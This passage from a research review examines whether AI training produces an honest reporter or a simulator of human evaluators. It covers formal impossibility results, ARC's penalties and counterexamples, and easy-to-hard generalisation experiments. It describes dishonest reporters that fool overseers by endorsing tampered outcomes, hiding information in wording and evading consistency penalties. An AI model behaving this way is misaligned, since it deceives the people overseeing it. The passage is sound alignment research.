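Another condition is that the agent's decision must not influence anything else that affects the reward. This condition fails if an engineer reads the AI's answer before judging the code and finds it persuasive. Friedl and colleagues cite work by Ceriscioli and Mohan that partly extends Richens and Everitt's theorem to such cases.

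Suppose the engineer makes no learnable mistakes in training but would make some on adversarial code whose faults are too subtle for her to detect. The best policies for telling the truth and for matching her verdict are then the same in training but different on the adversarial code, so Lemma 1 applies. This gives Theorem 5.2, which states that if a training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

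Developers could train on harder code with a better engineer, but the theorem would still apply if she made learnable mistakes under even one distribution.

### How realistic is robust capability?

The guarantee that honest answers are true and the guarantee of a simulator both depend on Richens and Everitt's theorem, which assumes an agent that copes with every local intervention on every variable. Richens and Everitt list this assumption as a limitation. They expect that an agent that copes with fewer interventions would still reveal some causal knowledge, but a less complete model. Theorem 5.2 depends less on this assumption, because its proof only has to show that one possible simulator ties with the honest agent.

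Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if goals can be sequences of any length, no imperfect agent in a broad class stays close to the best possible performance on every goal. Small failures can compound, so an agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible at one step does less than 1 per cent as well as possible at 500 such steps in a row. This is only indirect evidence against the assumption that Friedl and colleagues make, because the result concerns goals rather than changes to the environment, and a reporter that answers one question at a time does not face the same compounding.

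Weaker forms of competence still imply some knowledge. Lu and colleagues also bound the error in an agent's model of the chance that a given action in one state leads to another state. If the true chance is one half, and the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on suitable goals of up to nine steps, the estimate recovered from its behaviour is off by at most 0.094. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) contains a related theorem for agents that are competent only on average across a range of tasks. Such an agent may know some latent facts well and others badly, so even if it is honest, developers who cannot check the facts may be unable to tell which answers to rely on.

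### What the formal setting leaves out

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share one set of variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, so an honest reporter doesn't have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only when it lacks information. These assumptions make honest reporting easier than it is likely to be in practice, so the impossibility result does not depend on a difficult translation or a confused evaluator. The results apply only to questions about the values of variables, such as "Is it sunny?", and not to questions about causal structure, such as "Does sunshine raise the temperature?"

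The agents also report a single value rather than a probability for each possible value. In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues give this as one difference between their problem and the literature on proper scoring rules. They add that, according to a proof by Heinrich, no scoring rule makes the most probable value the best report. But that proof concerns continuous distributions, and the variables in their paper are discrete. For a variable with finitely many values, it is enough to score answers as right or wrong, according to *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015). For example, suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, expects a reward of 0.6 for answering "sunshine" and 0.2 for either of the others. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) gives the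 same result for distributions over counts. Friedl and colleagues use this kind of score to reward truthful answers, so the remark about Heinrich does not affect their theorems.

### What indifference leaves open

Theorem 5.2 applies only to an indifferent training strategy. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either. The two agents need not be equally likely. If developers cannot rule out any agent with a perfect training record, they cannot rule out the simulator, which has one. The theorem would hold whether training produced a simulator in nearly every run or in one run in a million. By the same reasoning, an indifferent strategy may output an honest agent.

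The abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish this without the assumption of indifference. A strategy can reward only behaviour and still favour one of two agents that behave identically in training. For example, an algorithm that doesn't change an agent with a perfect record will return an honest agent if it starts with one. But developers would need to know that the starting agent was honest to rely on this.

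Another way to give up indifference is to examine how an agent computes its answers. A training strategy's record contains observable variables, policies and rewards, but nothing about the agent's internal computation. A strategy that rejected agents for modelling the evaluator could distinguish between two agents that behave the same way. Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback from interpretability methods in future work. Developers would first need a reliable way to recognise the computation they wanted to reject.

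In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to separate facts from people's claims about them, and acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem. Harris and colleagues (August 2026) try to use a model's ability to simulate evaluators, since simulating an evaluator who is never fooled would amount to telling the truth. They describe the evaluator in each training prompt, and after training they describe a better evaluator than any in the training prompts.

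In one experiment, a model judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for endorsing one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt after training described an evaluator with no suggestibility, models trained with accurate descriptions endorsed 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, against 47.9 per cent for models trained without descriptions. The 21.6 per cent average combines six runs that learned to follow the description with three that did not. For half of the range of suggestibility, the training reward favoured the truth, and the experimenters knew the answer to every sum. The experiment therefore shows that a description of the evaluator can change a model's answers, but it does not test questions that no evaluator could check.

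Ordinary training may favour some goals over others even without such additions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object such as a red cross. Some agents had a second goal object in a later stage of training. Brown and Young then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour, although heading for crosses had earned the same reward in training as heading for red things. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second.

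Each agent's choices were also fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the other pairs. Brown and Young then built a model with only a few parameters that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. So training can predictably favour one of two goals that earn the same reward. The maze results do not show which reporter training would favour, because neither honesty nor simulation has an obvious counterpart in shape or colour.

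## Is the honest reporter simpler or faster to learn?

When two reporters earn the same score, training may still favour the one that is simpler to specify or quicker to run. Many researchers expect the honest reporter to be that one. By 2021 Christiano had discussed alignment with machine-learning researchers for seven years. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he gave his impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some way to get capable models to report their beliefs rather than game the loss. He added that many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project.

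### Why honesty might be easy

An honest reporter only has to translate the SmartVault predictor's existing conclusions into words, while a simulator also has to infer what a person would conclude from the video. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translation is the most natural way to answer. To answer even one question, a simulator also needs the human's whole model of the world, including how all her concepts relate. An honest reporter needs only definitions, in the predictor's terms, of the concepts in the question, and a question about the diamond's location involves just a few.

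Another reason for optimism is that language models learn to predict a huge quantity of text before developers train them to answer questions. In much of that text, people state what they believe to be true. Predicting a good textbook takes some knowledge of its subject, so the model may already link facts to the words for them. Training on easy questions might then only need to strengthen those links.

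But the same text also trains the model to predict what people write, which is most of what a simulator does. Textbook authors are usually right about easy matters but share the mistakes of their time on hard ones, and a model trained to continue their text may repeat those mistakes. Pretraining therefore makes both reporters easier to learn, and it's unclear which it helps more. Christiano and colleagues saw this ambiguity in the language models of 2021. They write that if such models become harder to understand as they improve, it will be less and less clear whether the models' words explain their own beliefs or predict what a human would say.

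### Reusing a model of people

The simulator can be very simple to specify if the predictor already represents people. Christiano gives illustrative figures for this in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He measures simplicity by the number of bits needed to specify a model. Under a *simplicity prior*, each additional bit halves the probability that a model has before any data arrive.

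Suppose the AI's model of the world takes a trillion bits. An honest reporter adds 10,000 bits, because it has to encode what the words of a natural language mean in terms of that model. A simulator adds 1,000 bits, because the model already represents people who understand the language, and the simulator only has to locate where the model represents the answers they enter into the training set. The 9,000-bit difference is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but it makes the simulator 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable under the prior.

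An honest reporter might be able to reuse the same material. Hubinger (2021) points out in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that a world model with people in it should contain a lot of information about language. He thinks reusing this information could very plausibly make up the whole difference, but describes two cases in which it would not. If the AI represents people neuron by neuron, there may be no easy way to get the meaning of a word from the neurons. If it instead represents how people turn their thoughts into sentences, including their biases, the simplest way to reuse that procedure is to copy the biases too, which would make the supposedly honest reporter behave like a simulator.

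Christiano and colleagues argue that even if a reporter couldn't reuse the predictor's knowledge of people, it could build its own model of them, and that this could still be simpler than translation. Their 2021 report therefore concentrates on simulators that reuse nothing.

### What a head start is worth

A preference measured in bits can be weighed against the label errors that favour the simulator. Suppose training selects the reporter that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the reporter and to encode the labels given its answers. Encoding a label to which the reporter gave probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits. Suppose also that the honest reporter is 200 bits shorter than the simulator, and that each gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 on yes-or-no questions.

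When a label is correct, both reporters pay log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.01 bits. When the evaluator makes a mistake that the simulator predicts, the simulator again pays 0.01 bits and the honest reporter pays log₂(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits. The honest reporter's extra cost is

log₂(0.99/0.01) = log₂ 99 ≈ 6.63 bits.

Thirty such errors cost it 198.9 bits, which leaves it about one bit ahead. The thirty-first puts the simulator ahead by 5.5 bits. Correct labels cost both reporters the same, so 31 errors do as much harm among a million labels as among a thousand. The number depends on how confident the reporters are:

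| Probability each reporter gives its own answer | Extra cost of one predictable error | Errors that reverse a 200-bit preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.17 bits | 64 |
| 0.99 | 6.63 bits | 31 |
| 0.999 | 9.96 bits | 21 |

With Christiano's figures, the simulator is 9,000 bits shorter than the honest reporter, so it starts with an advantage even if the labels contain no errors. At a confidence of 0.99, developers could overcome that advantage with 1,358 cases in which the label is right and the simulated evaluator would have been wrong. As before, though, a simulator of whoever supplied those labels would also get these cases right. Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano supposes that simulating a more elaborate labelling process takes 2,000 bits. That simulator is 8,000 bits shorter than the honest reporter, and labels from the elaborate process will never count against it.

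### When the AI's concepts are not ours

Translation takes more bits the more the AI's concepts differ from human ones. Researchers call this difference an *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to model the world. A person may think of the vault in terms of solid objects while the predictor tracks atoms. Or a predictor might make long-range forecasts from regularities in how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues think a mismatch as clean as the one with atoms is unlikely. They worry far more about messy models, whose parts do not match any concept a person would recognise.

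A mismatch also limits what better-informed evaluators can do. Suppose people could adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the camera's video. That model might contain nothing that represents "diamond" or "robber", so people using it could predict the video perfectly and still be unable to label whether the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues work out one mismatch in detail with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from the changing counts they have learned to recognise kinds of object, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The honest reporter has to specify the exact pattern of cells behind each kind of object, while the simulator has to specify the rules by which people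 expect objects to behave. If the objects consisted of many more cells, the patterns would take proportionally longer to describe, but a rule such as "moves diagonally" would hardly change. With large enough objects, the simulator becomes simpler than the honest reporter. It can also become faster, because the honest reporter has to check every cell of a pattern.

### Five penalties

Developers can try to change training's bias by adding a penalty to the loss that is meant to fall more heavily on the simulator. Christiano and colleagues examine five such penalties through a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" looks for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely.

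**Complexity.** The most direct proposal is to penalise the reporter's length. Developers could strengthen the effect by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, since an honest reporter would then need only a few definitions while a simulator would still need the entire human model. The counterexample is a predictor with a very large model. The simulator's length stays fixed because it depends only on the human's model, but the honest reporter's translation can grow with no obvious limit. If the predictor represents physical fields, even an honest reporter that only counts the people in a room has to define atoms, then molecules, then solid bodies before it can define a person.

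An honest reporter may need less computation time than one that simulates a person. The simulator has to work out what the person would believe, which requires inference across her whole model. The predictor has already done its own inference, so the honest reporter may only have to look up the result. But in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, a lookup can be slow if the answer depends on many of them, and simulating human inference can be fast if the training cases are easy. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but these give the honest reporter no advantage if they defeat it too. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this counterexample than about their earlier ones, because developers might be able to choose training cases that are hard for a simulator and easy for a reporter with access to what happened.

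The predictor produces its predicted video at the very end of its computation. A simulator needs that video, while an honest reporter can use the predictor's earlier results. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips long after he has gone. The honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out the rip, because the rip is what will alert the human. To favor the honest reporter, developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads, as well as for its own.

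The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera undetectably and only later steals the diamond. At the moment of tampering, the predictor can already predict what the human will believe, but not yet what will happen to the diamond. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will think so. It would finish before the honest reporter but would wrongly report that the stolen diamond was safe.

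Developers could estimate how many predictors a reporter works with and penalise reporters that work with many. An honest reporter might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. It would produce nonsense if attached to a predictor that uses those variables for something else. A simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

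A simulator can avoid this penalty by checking a few of the predictor's variables before it answers, and giving nonsensical answers unless the variables have the expected values. It then works with only one predictor. It has to store a description of that predictor to make the checks, but the description can be short even when the predictor is enormous, just as a few physical laws can govern a vast number of atoms.

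The last penalty is for inconsistency across cases, which appears in how answers relate to each other. In the earlier example of suspicious memory accesses, an honest reporter gives tampering a 49 per cent chance and real success a 1 per cent chance. It treats the two as independent, so they occur together in about 0.5 per cent of cases. A simulator gives each about a 25 per cent chance. If it treated them as independent, they would occur together in about 6 per cent of cases, but in its answers they do so in fewer than 1 per cent, because the human needs only one of them to explain why the diamond looks safe. Developers could penalise this kind of correlation without knowing what the memory accesses do.

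A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers until the correlation disappears. To make the right adjustments, it needs information about where the human's model goes wrong, and getting this seems to require running the whole predictor many times. But Christiano and colleagues suggest that if the human's model has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹²N, an intermediate model of size 2N might reveal the same mistakes with negligible computation. They call the argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check may well let an honest reporter use much less computation than a dishonest one.

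### Making the translation pay for itself

In a 2021 essay, Christiano takes a different approach to the simulator's 9,000-bit lead. The honest reporter takes many bits to describe because it specifies the meaning of language, even though the world model already contains people who know it. He proposes using the reporter's translation to shorten the description of those people.

The model has two outputs, or heads, one honest and one that predicts human answers. A first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. With a world model of N bits this costs N/2 + 11,000. A second stage fills in the rest, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training set. Most ways of filling in the people would have them use words wrongly, and the heads would disagree. If only one way in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has them use words correctly, the condition saves 10,000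 bits, and the total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

This is as many bits as the simulator needs alone. Christiano expects the method at best to remove the simulator's advantage, and adds another step to give the honest reporter the advantage. The developers collect a small dataset that an ordinary evaluator labels correctly, and a larger one that also includes examples she gets wrong, with her labels corrected by the more elaborate labelling process. The two heads have to agree only on the small dataset, but the first head has to fit the large one. A simulator of the ordinary evaluator can't fit it. An honest first head can, with a total of N + 1,000 bits. A simulator of the elaborate process can too, but the total is then at least N + 2,000 bits. Christiano calls the assumptions behind these calculations "somewhat-heroic".

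Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, found several ways to defeat the part of the proposal meant to remove the simulator's advantage. In one, a dishonest model imposes a more useful condition than agreement between heads, such as requiring the world model to predict one part of each training input from the other. Meeting that condition may already determine most of how people use language, in which case agreement between the heads would save fewer additional bits than the translation takes to specify. Hubinger thinks this is probably the most serious problem for the original proposal.

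He then tries requiring agreement on all possible inputs, not just those in the dataset. This requires an exception for questions that people would not understand, since an honest answer should differ from theirs there. The exception creates a loophole, because the model can meet the requirement in few bits by describing people who understand nothing. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and thinks it is basically fatal to the revised version. A model could also save bits by describing people who avoid complicated situations. If these people never choose to live for a million years, for example, the model doesn't have to specify what they would say after doing so. He suggests that a simple definition of basic facts that doesn't refer to people might make the approach work.

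### The prizes of 2022

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to handle every counterexample the centre had listed so far. None solved the problem in the worst case, and the centre described a further counterexample for each of the main families of proposals.

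The most popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. An honest description of the world should help, but a reporter can also encode information in its choice of words. Even if developers restrict the wording and require consistent answers, the reporter may still be able to encode information in details that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The centre regards it as a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this efficiently, so proposals that blocked the simpler codes won prizes.

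Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has hardly changed. A simulator's answers do this when the robber's screen goes up slightly faster. Developers would have to use the change in the predictor's state as a measure of the change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state only slightly but may greatly change the world it describes. An honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly too.

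Other entrants wanted to limit what the reporter can see. Some would penalise it for reading too many of the predictor's values. This fails for the same reason as the penalty on late results, since the reporter can need fewer values to work out what the human will believe than to work out the truth. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, among others, proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it still answers many questions but no longer reveals what the camera shows. But the most efficient compression would discard everything that has no meaning for the human, and it could do this by simulating her and encoding only her conclusions. The centre doubts that this is always computationally feasible, and says the proposal does seem to make a dishonest reporter's job harder.

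Abram Demski proposed testing whether a reporter's answers are based on causes or appearances. The developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches one answer, rerun the computations that depend on it, and ask a human whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by using a small part of the state as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the human as usual. If somebody has altered it, the reporter reads the alteration as a code for a changed world and simulates a human imagining that world. Altering the signal is the smallest change available, so the test will select it.

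One family of proposals has the predictor give part of its work to another AI that reasons in human terms. A simulator gains little from this help because it has already done that reasoning, whereas an honest translation should save the predictor some effort. But the predictor could also describe an imaginary room where a computer is running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The helper would work out what the computer displays, and the predictor would get its result without reporting anything truthfully.

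The proposal closest to ordinary practice was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Translation may be the simplest policy for a weak predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. The centre connects this with a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained early to be honest will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new way of modelling the world, much as a predictor of the Game of Life might switch from tracking whole objects to tracking cells. Even if the new model has little influence at first, an honest reporter needs a new translation for it. Adding a simulator for just that part could be simpler, and the reporter would then be honest or dishonest depending on how the predictor represents a fact.

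### What researchers have measured

All of these arguments assume that training favours simple reporters, and there is good evidence that neural networks in general are biased towards simplicity. In 2019 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis repeatedly filled a small network with random parameters and recorded which yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs it computed. Although there are 2¹²⁸ such functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), some appeared many times, and the frequent ones tended to have short descriptions. In 2025 Chris Mingard, Louis and colleagues weakened this bias by changing how widely the initial parameters varied. The networks then generalised less well when the function they had to learn was simple.

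These experiments show that simple functions have an advantage, but they don't show whether honesty or simulation is the simpler function. They used tables of answers for seven binary inputs, which are very different from a translation between two models of the world. Neither these experiments nor Brown and Young's maze experiments measured the honest reporter or the simulator. Christiano's figures of 1,000 and 10,000 bits are assumptions, as is the 200-bit lead in the worked example.

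The relevant measure of simplicity is also uncertain. Hubinger notes that if training penalises the sum of the squares of a network's parameters, it favours spreading a computation evenly over all of them, but that this preference disappears if the penalty is on the sum of their absolute values. One of his objections to the two-headed model depends on which penalty better describes real networks, and he is not convinced that either does.

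### Possible cases and likely ones

An optimist can accept every counterexample and still expect an honest reporter. Each counterexample describes an imagined predictor, usually with the added assumption that simulation is much easier than translation. Real networks do not do inference in one tidy Bayes net, and their concepts may turn out to be close enough to ours for translation to stay short. A penalty that fails for an imaginary predictor with 10¹³ variables might still work on every system anyone builds.

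Christiano and colleagues give several reasons for studying the worst case anyway. They fear that a strategy that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to replace it. They can also test many strategies on paper in the time one experiment would take, and can consider systems more capable than any available. They expect a realistic predictor to use something similar to a tidy Bayes net for at least part of its reasoning. The messiness of a real system might only postpone the failure, so that a method that would break down at 10⁹ parameters in the tidy case lasts until 10¹².

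These are good reasons to look for a strategy that comes with a guarantee, and the counterexamples show that none of the five penalties provides one. But they are much weaker evidence about what ordinary training will produce. Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that training on easy questions will simply work, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent.

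Christiano and colleagues advised a developer who had to act at once to train many reporters, with different combinations of penalties and different sources of labels, and to reject an action if any of them reports tampering. One honest reporter would then be enough to catch the problem. The method fails if training rewards some reporters for raising alarms or for differing from the rest, because an alarm would no longer be a sign of honesty. They thought the method could plausibly work in practice for ontology mismatch, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to carry out optimisation of their own.

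## Do models trained on checkable questions stay accurate on harder ones?

Arguments about simplicity and speed don't settle which reporter results from training, but experiments might. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed training a model to answer some kinds of question accurately, then testing whether it is also accurate on a kind left out of training. At the time he knew of nobody who planned to do this.

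### A translation experiment

His example is a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. To predict French well, it must use what it knows about grammar, the meanings of words and tone. Its developers want it to answer English questions about French sentences. They can check grammar in a textbook and definitions in a dictionary, but they can't tell whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. So they train the model on questions about grammar and definitions, and ask whether it will also answer questions about tone accurately without being trained on them.

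| What training selects for | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plausible answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate answers | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

In a real experiment, bilingual speakers would grade the answers about tone afterwards. A model might do worse on tone only because tone is harder than grammar, so Christiano suggests comparing two models on the same kind of question after training only one of them on it.

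He guessed that the experiment would fail without the row for plausible answers. Someone who knows no French can still tell that a definition of a French word doesn't answer the question "Is the author angry or sad?" Training against such replies leaves models that give either accurate answers about tone or convincing false ones. Since the model already has to be accurate about grammar and definitions, accuracy about tone may be the easiest thing for it to learn. Developers could also penalise claims about tone that fit badly with the sentence's literal meaning.

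Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 per cent. His biggest concern was that success might not extend to other subjects. Language models learn from text that contains many honest explanations of French sentences and little convincing nonsense about them. That would help a model answer honestly about French, but not about subjects that no human understands. A better test might use a model that plays StarCraft and has never read anything about the game.

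He also wanted only three to five kinds of question, although neural networks usually generalise better from a large variety. The case that matters has few kinds: questions people answer quickly, those that take careful thought, those people get right only after very thorough analysis, and those they never get right. Developers can train on the first three kinds but have to hope that the model generalises correctly to the fourth.

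### What would tell the reporters apart

Accurate answers about tone would be evidence of honesty only if an evaluation simulator would have answered differently, so the experiment must meet four conditions.

The training labels must be correct, since a simulator would fit predictable mistakes better than an honest reporter would. Some test questions must be ones the evaluator would get wrong in a way the model could predict, because the reporters give the same answers to all the others. The model must also represent the correct answers internally, since otherwise an honest reporter would make mistakes too. The experimenter must know the correct answers to the test questions and keep them out of the training data.

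Overall accuracy can hide the difference between an honest reporter and a simulator even when the experiment meets all these conditions fairly well. Suppose the evaluator would get 5 of 100 yes-or-no test questions wrong. A simulator gives the evaluator's answers, so it scores 95. An honest reporter that knows 90 answers and guesses the other 10 also averages 95. On the 5 questions that the evaluator gets wrong, the simulator scores zero, while the honest reporter averages 4.75 if the questions it guesses on are spread evenly across the test. The experimenter therefore needs many questions that the evaluator gets wrong and should score them separately.

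Whether truthful reporting carries over can also depend on what the model believes about its training questions. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes models trained to say whether their previous answer was true, which normally carried over to other situations. In one version, every training question was one the model consistently got wrong in the same way. Correct labels then contradicted the model's beliefs, and most of the carryover disappeared. Labels that matched the model's false beliefs restored much of it. So a correct label may do little to teach a model to report its beliefs if the model doesn't believe the label.

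### From easy questions to hard ones

Most of the relevant experiments study *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which a model trains on questions with reliable labels and then faces harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used school and college science questions, general-knowledge trivia and arithmetic word problems. They measured what share of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

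(accuracy after easy training − accuracy untrained) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy untrained),

where all three accuracies are on hard questions. If a model scores 50 per cent untrained, 60 per cent after hard training and 58 per cent after easy training, the share is 80 per cent.

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on easy questions usually gave between 70 and 100 per cent of the benefit of training it on hard ones. "Training" here could mean as little as putting ten solved examples in the prompt. The share fell when the gap in difficulty was larger. On college science and mathematics, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 per cent of the benefit and third-grade examples 57 per cent. Hase and colleagues think the model acquired the relevant knowledge before this training, and that a few easy examples were enough to bring it out whatever the difficulty of the question.

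These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes that honesty will generalise, but a simulator, which predicts what human evaluators would accept, could have produced them too. The people who write answer keys for third-grade science can also obtain correct keys for college science, so a simulator would get both right. Ten easy examples give it no reason to assume that the evaluator knows only third-grade science. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only on questions that people had labelled reliably, and that the results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. They also could not rule out that the models had memorised some of the test answers.

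In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models on competition mathematics problems from the three easiest of five difficulty levels, then tested them on 500 problems from all five. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 32.2 per cent of the test problems after this training, and 35.4 per cent after training on every level.

They also trained reward models on the easy levels to judge whether a solution and each of its steps were correct. This task is closer to reporting than problem solving is, because the model answers a question about a solution it has been given. When a reward model ranked 1,024 candidate solutions to each problem, the larger model's score rose to 52.5 per cent. Majority votes among 256 candidates, without a reward model, reached 43.4 or 46.0 per cent, depending on the training solutions. So judgement learned on easy problems was useful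 on a test that included hard ones. But experts can check the hard solutions too, and a reward model that had learned to predict their verdicts would rank the candidates in much the same order as one that had learned to judge correctness.

### Hard for people or hard for models

More recent results are less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined difficulty by how well language models do on a question. They collected the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing, which gives each question a difficulty β and each model an ability θ. The chance of a correct answer is

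1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)),

so a model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one that falls short by 1 has a 27 per cent chance. They divided each benchmark into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest, and trained seven models on one bin at a time.

Models improved most on questions close in difficulty to those they had trained on. The gain shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest group of questions did well on the next easiest groups but quickly got worse in the harder half.

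The disagreement with Hase and colleagues may be partly about what counts as hard. The number of reasoning steps a problem needs is a natural human measure of difficulty, but its correlation with difficulty for models was 0.49 on grade-school arithmetic and −0.08 on competition mathematics. The starting models also differed. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, so there may have been less knowledge left for easy examples to bring out.

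A test of honesty needs questions that are hard for people but easy for the model, rather than questions that are hard for models. The hardest bins contain the questions that most models get wrong, so a wrong answer there is probably due to ignorance. Kordi and colleagues do show that developers can't assume a model will be right on hard questions just because it is right on easy ones, even if the model is honest.

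New questions can also differ from old ones in ways other than difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on simpler instances of a task improved on harder instances under almost every training method. They barely improved or got worse when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, although a two-stage curriculum produced substantial transfer. If an AI has quite different concepts for the facts that people can't check, reporting those facts may be more like working in a new representation than solving a harder problem.

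Variety in the training data seems to help. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports experiments in which student models learned mathematics from a teacher model's feedback on their own attempts. Students trained on grade-school problems and students trained on very hard ones had average scores less than two points apart, and both generally did worse than students trained on a varied mixture.

### Closer to a discriminating test

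Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks make easy-to-hard methods look better than they are, because they often contain nothing more noticeable to a model than whether an answer is true. They paired correct and incorrect solutions to arithmetic problems, then added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The methods they tested included a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) trained only on comparisons between numbers. Accuracy fell for all the methods, and by more than 10 percentage points for most. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. A method can therefore judge an answer partly by whether someone agrees with it rather than by whether it is true.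 But the character had not supplied any training labels, so following the character's opinion is not the same as simulating the evaluator.

Researchers can also find questions that a model answers better than people do. One task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) asks which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, is more likely to be the man's. Human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time, and a model given correct labels was right 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such questions, people would get about 40 wrong and the model 20, so the model would correctly answer at least 20 or so that people get wrong. An experimenter could train the model on other questions about the posts, which the annotators answer reliably, then test it on those 20. This test would work only if the annotators' mistakes were predictable, because otherwise even a model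 that simulates the annotators could not reliably repeat them.

| Experiment | Correct training labels | Test questions the evaluator gets wrong | Model knows the answers | Experimenter knows the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Yes | Few | Partly | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Few | Partly | Yes |
| Kordi and colleagues | Yes | Few | Rarely in the hardest bins | Yes |
| Canavan and colleagues | Yes, for the easy-to-hard probe | Few, though a character endorses many wrong answers | Partly | Yes |
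| Blog authorship | No separate easy questions | About 40 per cent | At least half of those | Yes |

### Rewarding honest confidence

The easy-to-hard experiments score a model on whether its answers are right. Damani and colleagues also reward it for stating its confidence honestly, and measure how well this carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Their reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best to give the answer most likely to be correct.

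The Brier term alone would not have this effect, since a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic one creates a similar problem. An answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

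Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them. To measure *calibration error*, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The last column below gives averages over six datasets unlike the training data.

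| Training | Calibration error, familiar task | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
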